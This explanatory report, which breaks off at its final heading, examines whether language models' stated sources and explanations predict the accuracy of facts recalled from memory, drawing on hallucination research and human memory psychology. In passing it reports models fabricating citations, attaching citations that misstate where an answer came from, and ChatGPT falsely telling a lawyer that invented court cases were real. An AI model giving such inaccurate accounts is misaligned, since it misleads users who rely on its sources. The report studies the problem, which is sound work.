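# Whether a model's stated reasons for a recalled fact predict that fact's accuracy

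## What the question asks and how an answer is measured

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Training stores a great deal of factual information in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. Researchers call this stored information parametric memory. When a model answers from parametric memory, it often offers some support, such as the name of a source, and the reader has to decide how much weight to give that support.

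*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. Suppose a model answers correctly and attributes the fact to the band's Wikipedia article, which exists and is a likely place for the fact to have entered the training data. Suppose that on a second attempt it gives the same answer but cites a nonexistent 1997 history of the club, complete with author and publisher. Both answers look well supported, but a reader who checked the sources would find only the Wikipedia article and might reject the second answer even though it is correct.

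A false answer can also come with precise supporting detail. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports what three popular models answered in May 2025 when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title and placed the work at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek gave a different title from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third from MIT in 2007. The dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT's title was wrong but its university was right, which would have looked like corroboration to someone who knew where Kalai studied.

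Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and trace them to two causes. The first is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that data, they predict that a model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after its first stage of training. The second is that later training and testing reward guessing, since most tests give a point for a correct guess and nothing for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, illustrates the effect of guessing with results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got nearly as many right (22%), but it declined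 52% and got only 26% wrong.

A model can give a wrong answer even when its weights hold the right one. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model's weights held a fact, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and had it continue the passage or answer a question about the fact. The strongest models passed this test for 95–98% of the facts. But when they answered without writing out their reasoning first, the same models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts across varied questions. A stated reason could therefore carry some information that the answer alone does not.

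### Kinds of stated reason

A stated reason is anything a model offers in support of a recalled fact. The simplest kind is a source attribution, a statement of where the model learned the fact, such as "this comes from the band's Wikipedia article". An internal citation is a full reference, with authors, title and year, that the model generates from parametric memory. If no such work exists, it is a fabricated citation. An explanation gives grounds for the answer, for example that Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club. A claim to remember ("I distinctly recall this") gives no source or grounds. It resembles verbal confidence, a level of certainty that a model states in words or numbers, but it describes the manner of remembering without stating how likely the answer is to be right. Psychologists study the human counterpart of source attribution, called source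 monitoring, which is the set of processes by which people judge where a memory came from.

An attribution or citation such as "According to Wikipedia" can be read in two ways. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which points to a document that supports the output, from contributive attribution, which points to the data that caused it. A contributive attribution may have no single right answer, because a fact about a famous band, for example, appears in many training documents.

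Relatively few studies examine references that models produce from memory. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, counted 25 studies of this parametric attribution and 126 of systems that draw on outside documents. Much of what researchers know about model citations therefore comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and places them in the model's prompt. These systems are also easier to experiment on, because it is easier to edit a document in a prompt than one in the training data.

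### Truth, faithfulness and diagnostic value

People can easily confuse three questions about a stated reason: whether it is true, whether it is faithful, and whether it predicts that the answer is right.

A reason is true if what it asserts is true. For example, a cited book must exist and contain the claim, and the premises of an explanation must hold. A reason can also be partly true. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for 100 references across twenty computer-science topics. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 matched a real paper but had errors in the authors, journal, year or other fields, and 17 matched nothing. A separate request for marketing papers produced an invented reference that combined author names, part of a title and a journal from different real works, in perfect bibliographic format.

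Faithfulness concerns how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process, which is separate from how persuasive people find it (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that receives a document giving Berlin as Germany's capital, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The citation is faithful if the document shaped the answer. If the model instead recalled "Berlin" from its weights and then attached a document that happened to agree, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though the output is identical.

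To tell whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or from memory, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the passages with a false variant and ran the question again. A model that gave the false variant had used the passages, and one that repeated the original value had answered from memory. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of these memory-based claims still carried a citation, about the same rate as claims that came from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put unfaithful citations at roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, and Wallat and colleagues put them at up to 57%. These rates depend heavily on model and method. Abbas and colleagues found that their own figure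 roughly doubled if they edited the passages but not their titles. All three groups agree that a citation can misstate where an answer came from without any outward sign.

This report is mainly about diagnostic value, which is how well a signal separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A reason can have diagnostic value without being faithful. Suppose a model always answers from its weights and only then searches its weights for a well-known work that fits the answer. It finds one for 90 of every 100 true answers, because true statements tend to occur in many documents, and for 30 of every 100 false ones. All of its citations are unfaithful, because the cited works played no special part in producing the answers, but its cited answers are still much more likely to be correct than its uncited ones.

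A stated reason can also be faithful without predicting accuracy. "This comes from my training data" is true of every answer from parametric memory, so it does not help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Predicting a model's behaviour is also different from predicting its accuracy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their answers help an observer predict what the same model will do in related cases, and that for the best models the explanations correct about a third of the observer's wrong predictions. This is good evidence of some faithfulness, but it does not show whether the answers are true, because an explanation can accurately describe a mistaken rule.

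### Putting a number on it

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers from memory, 700 right and 300 wrong, and names a source for 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Source named | No source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Wrong | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Share right | 75.7% | 53.8% | 70.0% |

The likelihood ratio compares how often the signal accompanies right answers with how often it accompanies wrong ones. Here it is 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean that the source carries no information. Multiplying the ratio by the odds of being right before seeing the signal gives the odds after seeing it. The initial odds are 700 to 300, or 2.33 to 1, and a named source raises them to 3.11 to 1, a probability of 75.7%. The absence of a source has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, which lowers the odds to 1.17 to 1, or 53.8%. So in this example a missing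 source is stronger evidence against an answer than a named source is in its favour. Keeping only the sourced answers would raise accuracy by less than six percentage points, discard 140 correct answers and leave 180 false ones.

The final probabilities depend on how many answers are right overall, but the likelihood ratio does not. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. If it had named sources at the rates in the example, an answer with a source would have had only about a 30% chance of being right, compared with 24% overall, so most sourced answers would still have been wrong.

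AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sums up diagnostic value in one figure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Score an answer 1 if it has a source and 0 if it has none, then draw one right and one wrong answer:

- The right answer has a source and the wrong one lacks it with probability 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32.
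- Both have a source, or neither does, with probability 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.56.

The AUROC is 0.32 + 0.56 / 2 = 0.60. For comparison, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5's confidence on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and the questions differ, so this only gives a sense of scale.

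Psychologists use the same calculations for human confidence. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) starts from a table like the one above, with high and low confidence in place of source and no source. It recommends methods such as AUROC over simple correlations because a general habit of sounding confident distorts a correlation. AUROC mostly avoids that problem when confidence is rated on a graded scale. A yes-or-no signal is coarser, and a model that attaches a source to everything gets an AUROC of 0.5 however good its memory is.

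Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual rates of being right. If a calibrated model gives 75% confidence to a batch of answers, three quarters of them are right. A model that assigned 70% to each of the 1,000 answers above would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5, whereas one that assigned 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 but poor calibration. A source stated without a probability has no calibration until someone assigns it one, and the probabilities that fit one set of questions (75.7% and 53.8%) would be badly off on a harder set. A proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, takes account of both calibration and how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

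Most models can already supply some kind of confidence score. It may be verbal confidence, or it may be the token log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. A stated reason is worth having only if it has added value, meaning that it tells us something about accuracy that the confidence score does not. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the comparison has to be among answers with the same confidence:

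P(source named | right, confidence *c*) / P(source named | wrong, confidence *c*)

Suppose the confidence score gives an answer a 60% chance of being correct, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If correct answers with that score still cite a source 1.33 times as often as incorrect ones, a cited source raises the odds to 2 to 1 and the probability to 67%. If the ratio has dropped to 1, citing a source adds no information to the confidence score, whatever its AUROC on its own. A reason with a lower AUROC than confidence can still be useful if its errors are on different answers.

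### Why well-known facts distort the comparison

The main difficulty in measuring whether stated reasons predict accuracy is that well-known facts are easier both to recall and to source. A model could name sources and answer correctly mostly for well-known facts, even if the sources it names don't help predict whether a particular answer is correct once we account for how well known the fact is.

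The link between a subject's fame and a model's recall is well established. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, showed that a model's ability to answer a question relates to how many documents in its training data concern that question, and *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found a strong correlation between memorization and the popularity of the person or thing asked about. The effect persists in larger models. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro's weights held 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. The model directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it held and 63.3% of the rare facts it held.

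Much the same pattern holds for references. Among the real papers in Niimi's sample, the match between GPT-4.1's reference and the true record rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75), and beyond about 1,200 citations the model reproduced records nearly word for word. *GhostCite* (2026) found that the references recurring most often across repeated runs were to famous papers such as U-Net, a standard work in computer vision. A paper's fame is not quite the same as the fame of a fact inside it, but both probably reflect how often the material occurs in the training data, which is enough to produce the confound.

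This distortion can account for the entire apparent link between naming a source and being right. For example, 680 of the 1,000 answers might be about well-known facts and 320 about obscure ones, and the model might name a source for 90% of the well-known facts and 40% of the obscure ones, whether or not its answer is right.

| | Right (with source) | Wrong (with source) | Accuracy with source | Accuracy without |
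|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 560 (504) | 120 (108) | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Obscure | 140 (56) | 180 (72) | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| All | 700 (560) | 300 (180) | 75.7% | 53.8% |

The bottom row is the original example, with a likelihood ratio of 1.33 and an AUROC of 0.60. Within each group, the source has no diagnostic value. If the groups were "high confidence" and "low confidence" instead of "well-known" and "obscure", the same table would describe a stated reason that has diagnostic value overall but adds none beyond confidence.

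Studies of confidence have repeatedly found that differences between questions can inflate how well a measure seems to predict accuracy. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an extreme case. One question gets nine right answers out of ten, all with a certainty score of one, and another gets one right answer out of ten, all with a score of zero. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* found the same inflation in research on people, who look better at judging their own answers than they are when easy and hard trials are analysed together. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that methods for predicting hallucinations rely heavily on features of the question, such as its subject area or whether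 it offers two choices. They estimate how much the question alone would predict and subtract that from the total.

The pooled AUROC of 0.60 is of little use for judging whether a model's reasons reflect anything about how it recalled a particular fact. It is accurate for a reader who doesn't know whether a fact is famous, because that reader can learn something from a source that appears mainly with famous facts. But the reader could get the same information more easily from the question itself or from a confidence score, and Seo and colleagues found that predictors relying on such shortcuts fail when the mix of questions changes.

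A fair test compares answers of similar difficulty. The strictest version compares one model's answers to a single question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) does this by pairing right and wrong answers to the same question and counting how often the right one has the higher confidence. This removes everything that depends on the question, but it also drops every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Grouping different questions by difficulty keeps more of the data, but the result then depends on how well the groups match. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 measures on human data and found that many depend strongly on how well people do the task. If a more accurate model has a higher AUROC, the difference may therefore be partly due to its accuracy.

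A fair test also needs a confidence score from the same answers as its baseline. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) gives an example of such a comparison, though it studies confidence estimates and not stated reasons. It groups attempts by difficulty, computes the AUROC within each group that contains both right and wrong attempts, and averages the results, giving more weight to groups with more right–wrong pairs. Across nine benchmarks and four models, verbal confidence scored 0.74, and two estimates that drew on a record of the model's earlier attempts scored 0.78 and 0.79. A test of stated reasons must also check whether confidence and the reason together predict accuracy better than confidence alone, using answers that were not used to fit either prediction.

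## How people judge where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard account of how people judge a memory's origin, the source monitoring framework. In this framework, people infer the origin from whatever comes to mind along with the memory, usually without noticing, because memories carry no label that records it. Psychologists have long argued over whether a feeling of remembering carries any information that a confidence rating lacks.

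The framework grew out of work on a narrower problem, how people tell what they perceived from what they only imagined. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye called this reality monitoring and published a model of it in 1981. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, Johnson recalls that the work was prompted by a view psychologists had come to hold, that people understand events by filling them in with general knowledge and so risk remembering things that never happened. She wondered what keeps people from fabricating everything. She and Raye proposed that perceived events tend to leave more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while imagined events tend to leave more traces of the mental work of producing them. Someone who recalls the effort of picturing a scene therefore has some reason to think that she imagined it.

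The 1993 framework extends this reasoning to origins of every kind. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives everyday examples, such as whether a person took their medication or only thought about taking it, whether a story came from a tabloid or a news magazine, and whether a witness saw the knife at the scene or heard about it later. The framework also covers cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes someone else's idea for a new one of their own. People draw on evidence such as remembered sights and sounds, the setting, and what they felt and thought at the time. They usually weigh this evidence by quick rules of thumb. When the answer matters or the first impression is unclear, they may reason more slowly and check the possible source against other things they know.

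### One attribution, step by step

Suppose a woman tells a colleague that the old bridge in their town will close in March, and he asks where she learned that. She heard it from a neighbour, but she doesn't recall a voice or a place. She remembers the fact, a picture of the bridge, a twinge of annoyance and planning another route to work. The picture is the most vivid of these memories, and pictures of bridges usually come from newspapers, so within a second or two she answers "the paper".

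If the colleague looked doubtful, she might think it through further. The newspaper comes out on Thursdays, but she remembers working out the new route on a Tuesday. The neighbour was the only person she spoke to that day, so she changes her answer to the neighbour.

The quick answer went wrong in several places. If she was hunting for her keys while the neighbour talked, she may never have stored the sound of the voice. Such lapses hurt memory for sources more than memory for the items themselves, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*. She also mistook a picture of the bridge that she had formed while listening for one she had seen on a page, which is a failure of reality monitoring. Her rule about pictures and newspapers is usually right, but it was wrong here, and she relied on one vivid feature when she could have looked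 for more. The slower reasoning also has a weakness, because it depends on her other beliefs. If the paper had put the story on its website on Monday, the argument from Thursdays would fail. And if two neighbours with similar voices had both talked about the roadworks, she might not be able to work out which one she was remembering.

A person can be right about a fact but wrong about where she learned it. If she remembers that a bridge will close in March, and it will, naming the wrong source doesn't make her wrong about the closure. She can also correctly remember which friend told her something false.

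People can tell that they have met something before more easily than they can tell where. Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022), in *Recognition Memory*, describe experiments in which having very little time to respond impaired people's judgments about how items went together more than their judgments about whether they had met an item before. *Context familiarity is a third kind of episodic memory* examines the reverse, cases in which people recognise an item with low confidence but still name its source correctly.

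### Remembering and knowing

In 1985 Endel Tulving introduced a simple way to ask people about the experience of remembering. Participants study a list of words and later see those words mixed with new ones. They write R, for "remember", next to any word whose appearance in the list they can consciously recollect, and K, for "know", next to any word they recognise on some other basis (Gardiner, 1988). In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) told subjects that an R could be justified by, for example, something distinctive in the speaker's voice, the word that came before or after, or what they were thinking when they heard the word. They were to use K for words they were sure had been on the list but could not relive hearing, so "know" did not mean "guess".

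*Could masked conceptual primes increase recollection* recounts that Tulving wanted to find out which of two memory systems a person was using. Episodic memory lets people re-experience their own past, and semantic memory holds knowledge without that experience. Researchers later treated "remember" (R) and "know" (K) responses as measures of two processes within recognition, which is a different claim. The instructions also need care because people outside memory research use the two words differently. They link remembering with events and knowing with facts, but they don't reliably link "I remember" with recollection and "I know" with familiarity alone.

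How people learn affects "remember" and "know" judgments differently. In *Remembering and knowing*, subjects recognised more words when they had processed them deeply, and recognised pictures better than words. Both advantages appeared only in the "remember" judgments and reversed in the "know" judgments. Results like these persuaded many psychologists that the two judgments measure separate things.

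### One process or two

Yonelinas reviewed the two-process view in *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity* (2002), and Yonelinas, Aly and colleagues (2010), in *Recollection and Familiarity*, give its best-known mathematical form. Every item has some familiarity, and items that a person has studied are on average more familiar than new ones. Recollection brings back details of the occasion, but only for some items. Below a threshold it contributes nothing. If *R* is the chance of recollecting a studied word and *F* the chance that its familiarity alone is high enough to accept it, then

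P("old" | studied) = *R* + (1 − *R*) × *F*

A person should say "know" only when recollection fails and familiarity succeeds, so the rate of "know" answers is *F*(1 − *R*), where *F* is the probability of familiarity and *R* is the probability of recollection. If someone answers "remember" for 50% of the studied words and "know" for 20%, familiarity is 0.20 / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, twice the raw "know" rate.

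The rival view explains these judgments by a single quantity, memory strength. Donaldson (1996) argued that people set two cut-offs, calling a word old if its strength passes the lower one and saying "remember" if it also passes the higher one. Dunn (2004), in *Remember-Know*, used 72 studies with 400 conditions in total to examine five arguments said to rule this view out, and found each argument flawed.

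A small calculation shows why the view is hard to rule out. Suppose the strength of new words follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Studied words follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 1.5, or 2.5 if people studied them well. The lower cut-off is 0.75 and the upper is 1.5.

| | "Remember" | "Know" | "New" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied words | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Well-studied words | 84% | 12% | 4% |
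| New words | 7% | 16% | 77% |

Studying words better produces more "remember" answers and fewer "know" answers, much like the reversal above, although only strength has changed. This happens because the well-studied words have moved from between the two cut-offs to above the upper one. "Remember" answers are also more accurate. In a test with equal numbers of ordinary studied words and new words, 88% of "remember" answers would be right, compared with 63% of "know" answers. So neither the reversal nor the higher accuracy of "remember" answers shows that people have a second process.

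Pratte and Rouder (2012) ran three experiments with manipulations chosen to affect recollection and familiarity as differently as possible. The estimates of the two processes rose and fell together across conditions, and the researchers concluded that a single process explained the data more simply.

The two-process side has better evidence from other kinds of test. People with amnesia can lose most of their ability to recollect details while their sense of familiarity stays remarkably good. Researchers also plot how often people accept studied items against how often they accept new ones as people relax their standard for accepting an item. Yonelinas and colleagues predicted that this curve would flatten in tests where familiarity is little help, such as deciding which words had appeared together, and they count well over 50 published experiments that show this. The standard single-strength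 model can fit the results of some ordinary recognition tests but fits these results poorly.

They also say that "remember" reports can be inaccurate because people sometimes misunderstand the instructions and say "remember" when they cannot give a single detail. They recommend having people justify their "remember" answers during training. When people expect to have to justify an answer, their "remember" rates come closer to the estimates of recollection from confidence curves. Other researchers have used the wording of such justifications to predict accuracy. The effect of justification could reconcile much of the evidence, since memory may well involve two processes even if an unprompted "I remember" often reflects little more than a strong memory.

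### What the accounts predict at equal confidence

People are usually more confident when they say "remember" than when they say "know", so a raw difference in accuracy could come entirely from confidence. *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* describes the same confound in recordings of brain activity, and notes that some researchers control for it by comparing only items recognised with equal confidence. The theories make different predictions about accuracy in such a comparison.

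If recognition depends on a single memory strength, confidence and the "remember" judgment both measure it. Words with equal strength are equally likely to be old, so among words given the same confidence, a "remember" judgment should add no information about which are old. In practice it might add a little, because a four-point confidence scale is coarse and the words judged "remember" at each confidence level would tend to be the stronger ones. Two noisy measures of the same strength also give a better estimate than one.

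The two-process model predicts that "remember" answers will be more accurate than "know" answers, mainly at high confidence. Suppose a test has 1,000 studied words and 1,000 new ones, and consider only the answers people give with full confidence. They recollect 400 of the studied words, and familiarity alone produces full confidence for another 180 studied words and 60 new ones. The "know" answers are then right 75% of the time. The "remember" answers would all be right if recollection never occurred for new words. Yonelinas and colleagues put false "remember" answers at 0 to 5% of new items in ordinary tests. Even at 5%, or 50 words, 89% of the "remember" answers would be correct.

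John Wixted and Laura Mickes proposed a third possibility in 2010. Their model keeps both recollection and familiarity but lets each vary continuously from weak to strong. People combine the two signals to decide whether an item is old and how sure they are, and say "remember" when recollection is prominent. At equal confidence, "remember" and "know" answers should be equally accurate about whether the word was on the list, but "remember" answers should come with better memory for details such as the word's colour or position. The model depends on people giving the two signals equal weight. Cha and Dobbins point out in *Critical tests of the continuous dual-process model of recognition* that most two-process theories assume people trust recollection more.

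Ingram, Mickes and Wixted (2012), in *Recollection Can Be Weak and Familiarity Can Be Strong*, accept that a one-dimensional model can fit almost all results from the remember/know procedure. A more informative experiment therefore has to test memory for the source as well as the item, and record confidence separately from the remember/know judgment.

### Remembering words that nobody said

Building on a little-cited 1959 experiment by James Deese, Roediger and McDermott showed that the feeling of remembering can badly mislead people. They used lists of words that were all associated with one missing word. The list for "sleep" began "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream".

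In the first experiment, 36 undergraduates heard six lists of 12 words and wrote down what they could recall after each, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard, and the missing word on 40% of the lists. They wrote down any other word that had not been on the list for only 14% of the lists, so they were not guessing freely. On a later recognition test, they called 86% of the heard words, 84% of the missing words and 2% of unrelated new words "old". They were "sure" about 75% of the heard words and 58% of the missing ones.

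The second experiment added remember/know judgments. Thirty students heard 16 lists of 15 words. They recalled eight of the lists straight away and did arithmetic after the other eight. The final test also included words from eight lists they had not heard.

| | Called old | "Remember", as a share of those called old |
|---|---|---|
| Heard words, list recalled | 79% | 72% |
| Missing words, list recalled | 81% | 72% |
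| Heard words, arithmetic instead | 65% | 63% |
| Missing words, arithmetic instead | 72% | 53% |

For the recalled lists, students claimed to remember about 57% of the heard words on the test and 58% of the missing ones. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, so a "remember" answer did not help distinguish heard words from missing ones. For lists followed by arithmetic, the ratio was about 1.07. Students did much better with lists they had never heard, calling only 11% of the ordinary words "old", and most of those errors were "know" answers. Within the same test, a "remember" judgment could thus be good evidence that a word did not come from an unheard list but worthless for ruling out a missing word.

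Recalling a missing word made students more likely to falsely recognise it later. Students who had written one down recognised it 93% of the time, saying that they remembered it in 73% of cases and that they knew it in 20%. The only student who never recalled a missing word had noticed that the lists seemed designed to make her think of one. The experimenters replaced her data with another student's.

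In most earlier remember/know experiments, people who wrongly called a new word old usually marked it "know". Roediger and McDermott noted that the same should happen here if the missing word merely felt familiar because of its associates. To explain the "remember" answers, they suggested that students may have thought of "sleep" while listening and later mistook the thought for the speaker's voice. On this account, the word did come to mind during the list, and students were wrong only about its source. A simpler, single-strength explanation is that 15 related words make the missing word strong enough to pass the upper cut-off. The strict threshold model has the most trouble explaining these answers, since nobody can recollect hearing a word that was never spoken, unless a recollected thought counts.

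These rates come from lists built to produce the error, and the first experiment used some of Deese's most effective ones. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 such lists and found that some produced the error much more often than others. The experiments therefore show how high the rate of false remembering can go, but provide little evidence of how often it happens in daily life.

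### Giving reasons that were not the causes

People may have even less to go on when they explain their own judgments and actions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind what they do. In an example they borrow from the psychologist George Miller, people asked for their mother's maiden name answer at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can say only that it just came to them. Yet people give fluent answers when asked why they like someone or why they took a job, and Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where those answers come from.

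In one study, subjects took painful electric shocks while learning a task and then agreed to repeat it. Some had heard a good reason for going through it again, and others only that the experimenter was curious. Those given the poor reason learned better the second time and showed weaker physical reactions, as though they had decided that the shocks were not so bad. Yet they did not report significantly less pain. In another study, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, subjects wrote an essay against their own opinion and then shifted toward the view they had defended. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, the subjects gave their new opinion. They seem not to have noticed any change, so they could hardly have explained it.

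Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking inward. An explanation reached this way is correct when the plausible cause is the real one. They expect this mainly when the real cause is noticeable and is the sort of thing people would think of.

Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several supporting studies by Nisbett and his colleagues used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one of these found clear evidence that the subjects did have access to what had influenced them. The critics recommended asking under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it at all. Wilson continued to stress the limits. In *Self-Knowledge*, he and Elizabeth Dunn (not the Dunn of the remember/know dispute) list perception,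 motor learning, personality and attitudes among the areas where much of the mind is closed to introspection.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the best-known account of when verbal reports are useful evidence. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats their debate with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. Ericsson and Simon held that reports are useful when people voice what is in their minds at the time, for example while working through a problem aloud, and much weaker when someone asks afterwards for the reasons. By that standard, a student's report that a cough came just before the word "bed" is better evidence than the student's explanation of why the word came to mind, though the cough may have come before a different word.

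## Three views of what a model's stated reason is

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. A language model could similarly produce a reason that plausibly fits its answer. The reason could also come from the same stored knowledge as the answer, in which case a good reason would suggest that the answer is accurate. A third possibility is that a reader learns little from the reason until someone checks it. These views overlap, but they differ on when to trust a sourced answer.

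### The shared-memory view

On the shared-memory view, a model's answer and its reason both draw on what training stored about the subject. A fact that appears in many documents appears alongside many other facts, so training also strengthens its links to names, dates and works. A model with a strong memory of Oasis's first gig can name the band, the club, the city and a book that covers all three. A model trained on a single mention of the gig may name the wrong band and will have little true detail to give as a reason. Good reasons should therefore accompany true answers, even if the model has no record of where each fact came from.

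Niimi defends part of this view, but for references rather than the facts they support. Niimi treats accurate recall and fabrication as two outcomes of one process, which depends on how often a record occurs in the training data. Among the 68 references that matched a real paper but contained errors, those to more-cited papers tended to have more correct fields (a rank correlation of 0.67). Titles and first authors improved steadily from fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. If other facts behave like this, a model may need far fewer occurrences to recall the central fact than to recall the details around it, and a wrong detail would be only weak evidence against the answer.

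Fame does not make every detail more accurate. The accuracy of publication years had no relation to citation count, and Niimi suggests that the model estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active. The model can also confuse famous works with each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published two highly cited papers with nearly identical titles, in 2014 and 2020, and GPT-4.1 produced a reference with their names and a title that matches neither paper.

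An older result suggests that ordinary training can connect questions to documents. *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines* (2023) reports that GPT-3, given a few examples and no search tool, wrote web addresses in response to factual questions, and that nearly 90% of the documents at those addresses contained the right answer. But this may not require any link between a particular fact and a document. A long page about a famous person answers many questions about that person, and a model could guess the page's address from the name in the question.

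Another difficulty with this view is that its mechanism also makes well-known facts distort the comparison. A source is therefore useful only if the reader lacks a good measure of how strong the memory is.

### The composition view

On the composition view, a model writes its reason to fit the answer. The case for it begins with how developers train models. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, write that models are "often oblivious" to the sources of their knowledge, and blame standard pretraining for neglecting attribution. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023), in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, write that developers usually separate training text from its origin. Some of the text contains citations, but only for statements taken from other works, and the rest of an article has no source label.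 A model can therefore learn that people cite a certain paper for a certain claim without learning which document a given sentence came from.

Producing a plausible source is much easier. When a model writes its answer first, the answer becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next words. If it wrongly answers that Blur played their first gig at the Boardwalk, it may well cite the Wikipedia article on Blur, which exists and looks as plausible as a citation for the correct answer, Oasis.

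Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, asked a small Llama 2 model to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then to cite a source. The model named and summarised an article that does not exist. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, recounts the better-known case of the New York lawyers who filed a brief with invented court cases. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. These examples show that a false statement can come with a confident source, but not how much more often this happens with false statements than with true ones.

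Sarkar also argues that whenever a user asks a model to explain its output, the model simply runs again and predicts more text. If it has no access to the training data, weights or activations that produced the output, the explanation cannot describe them. Asking for the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer, but does not make the explanation better grounded. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation", text that reads like a justification but comes from outside the process it appears to explain.

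One reply is that people don't meet this standard either. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that people cannot report the activity of their own neurons, and that listeners usually want a reason that, if true, would make sense of the answer. Sarkar largely agrees that human explanations work this way, and accepts that a model's explanations can help users evaluate its output. There is also newer evidence that models have some access to their own processes. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes work in which GPT-5 and similar models were about as good as people at reporting how much weight they had given to different factors in a decision, which the earlier GPT-4o could not do. This counts against the claim that models cannot report on their own processes, though weighing factors in a decision is quite different from recalling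 a fact.

The more important gap for this report is that Sarkar's argument concerns faithfulness, and unfaithful citations can still help predict whether an answer is accurate. The composition view rules this out only if models produce sources just as easily for false answers as for true ones. The Blur example makes this believable, but measurement is needed to establish it.

### The testing view

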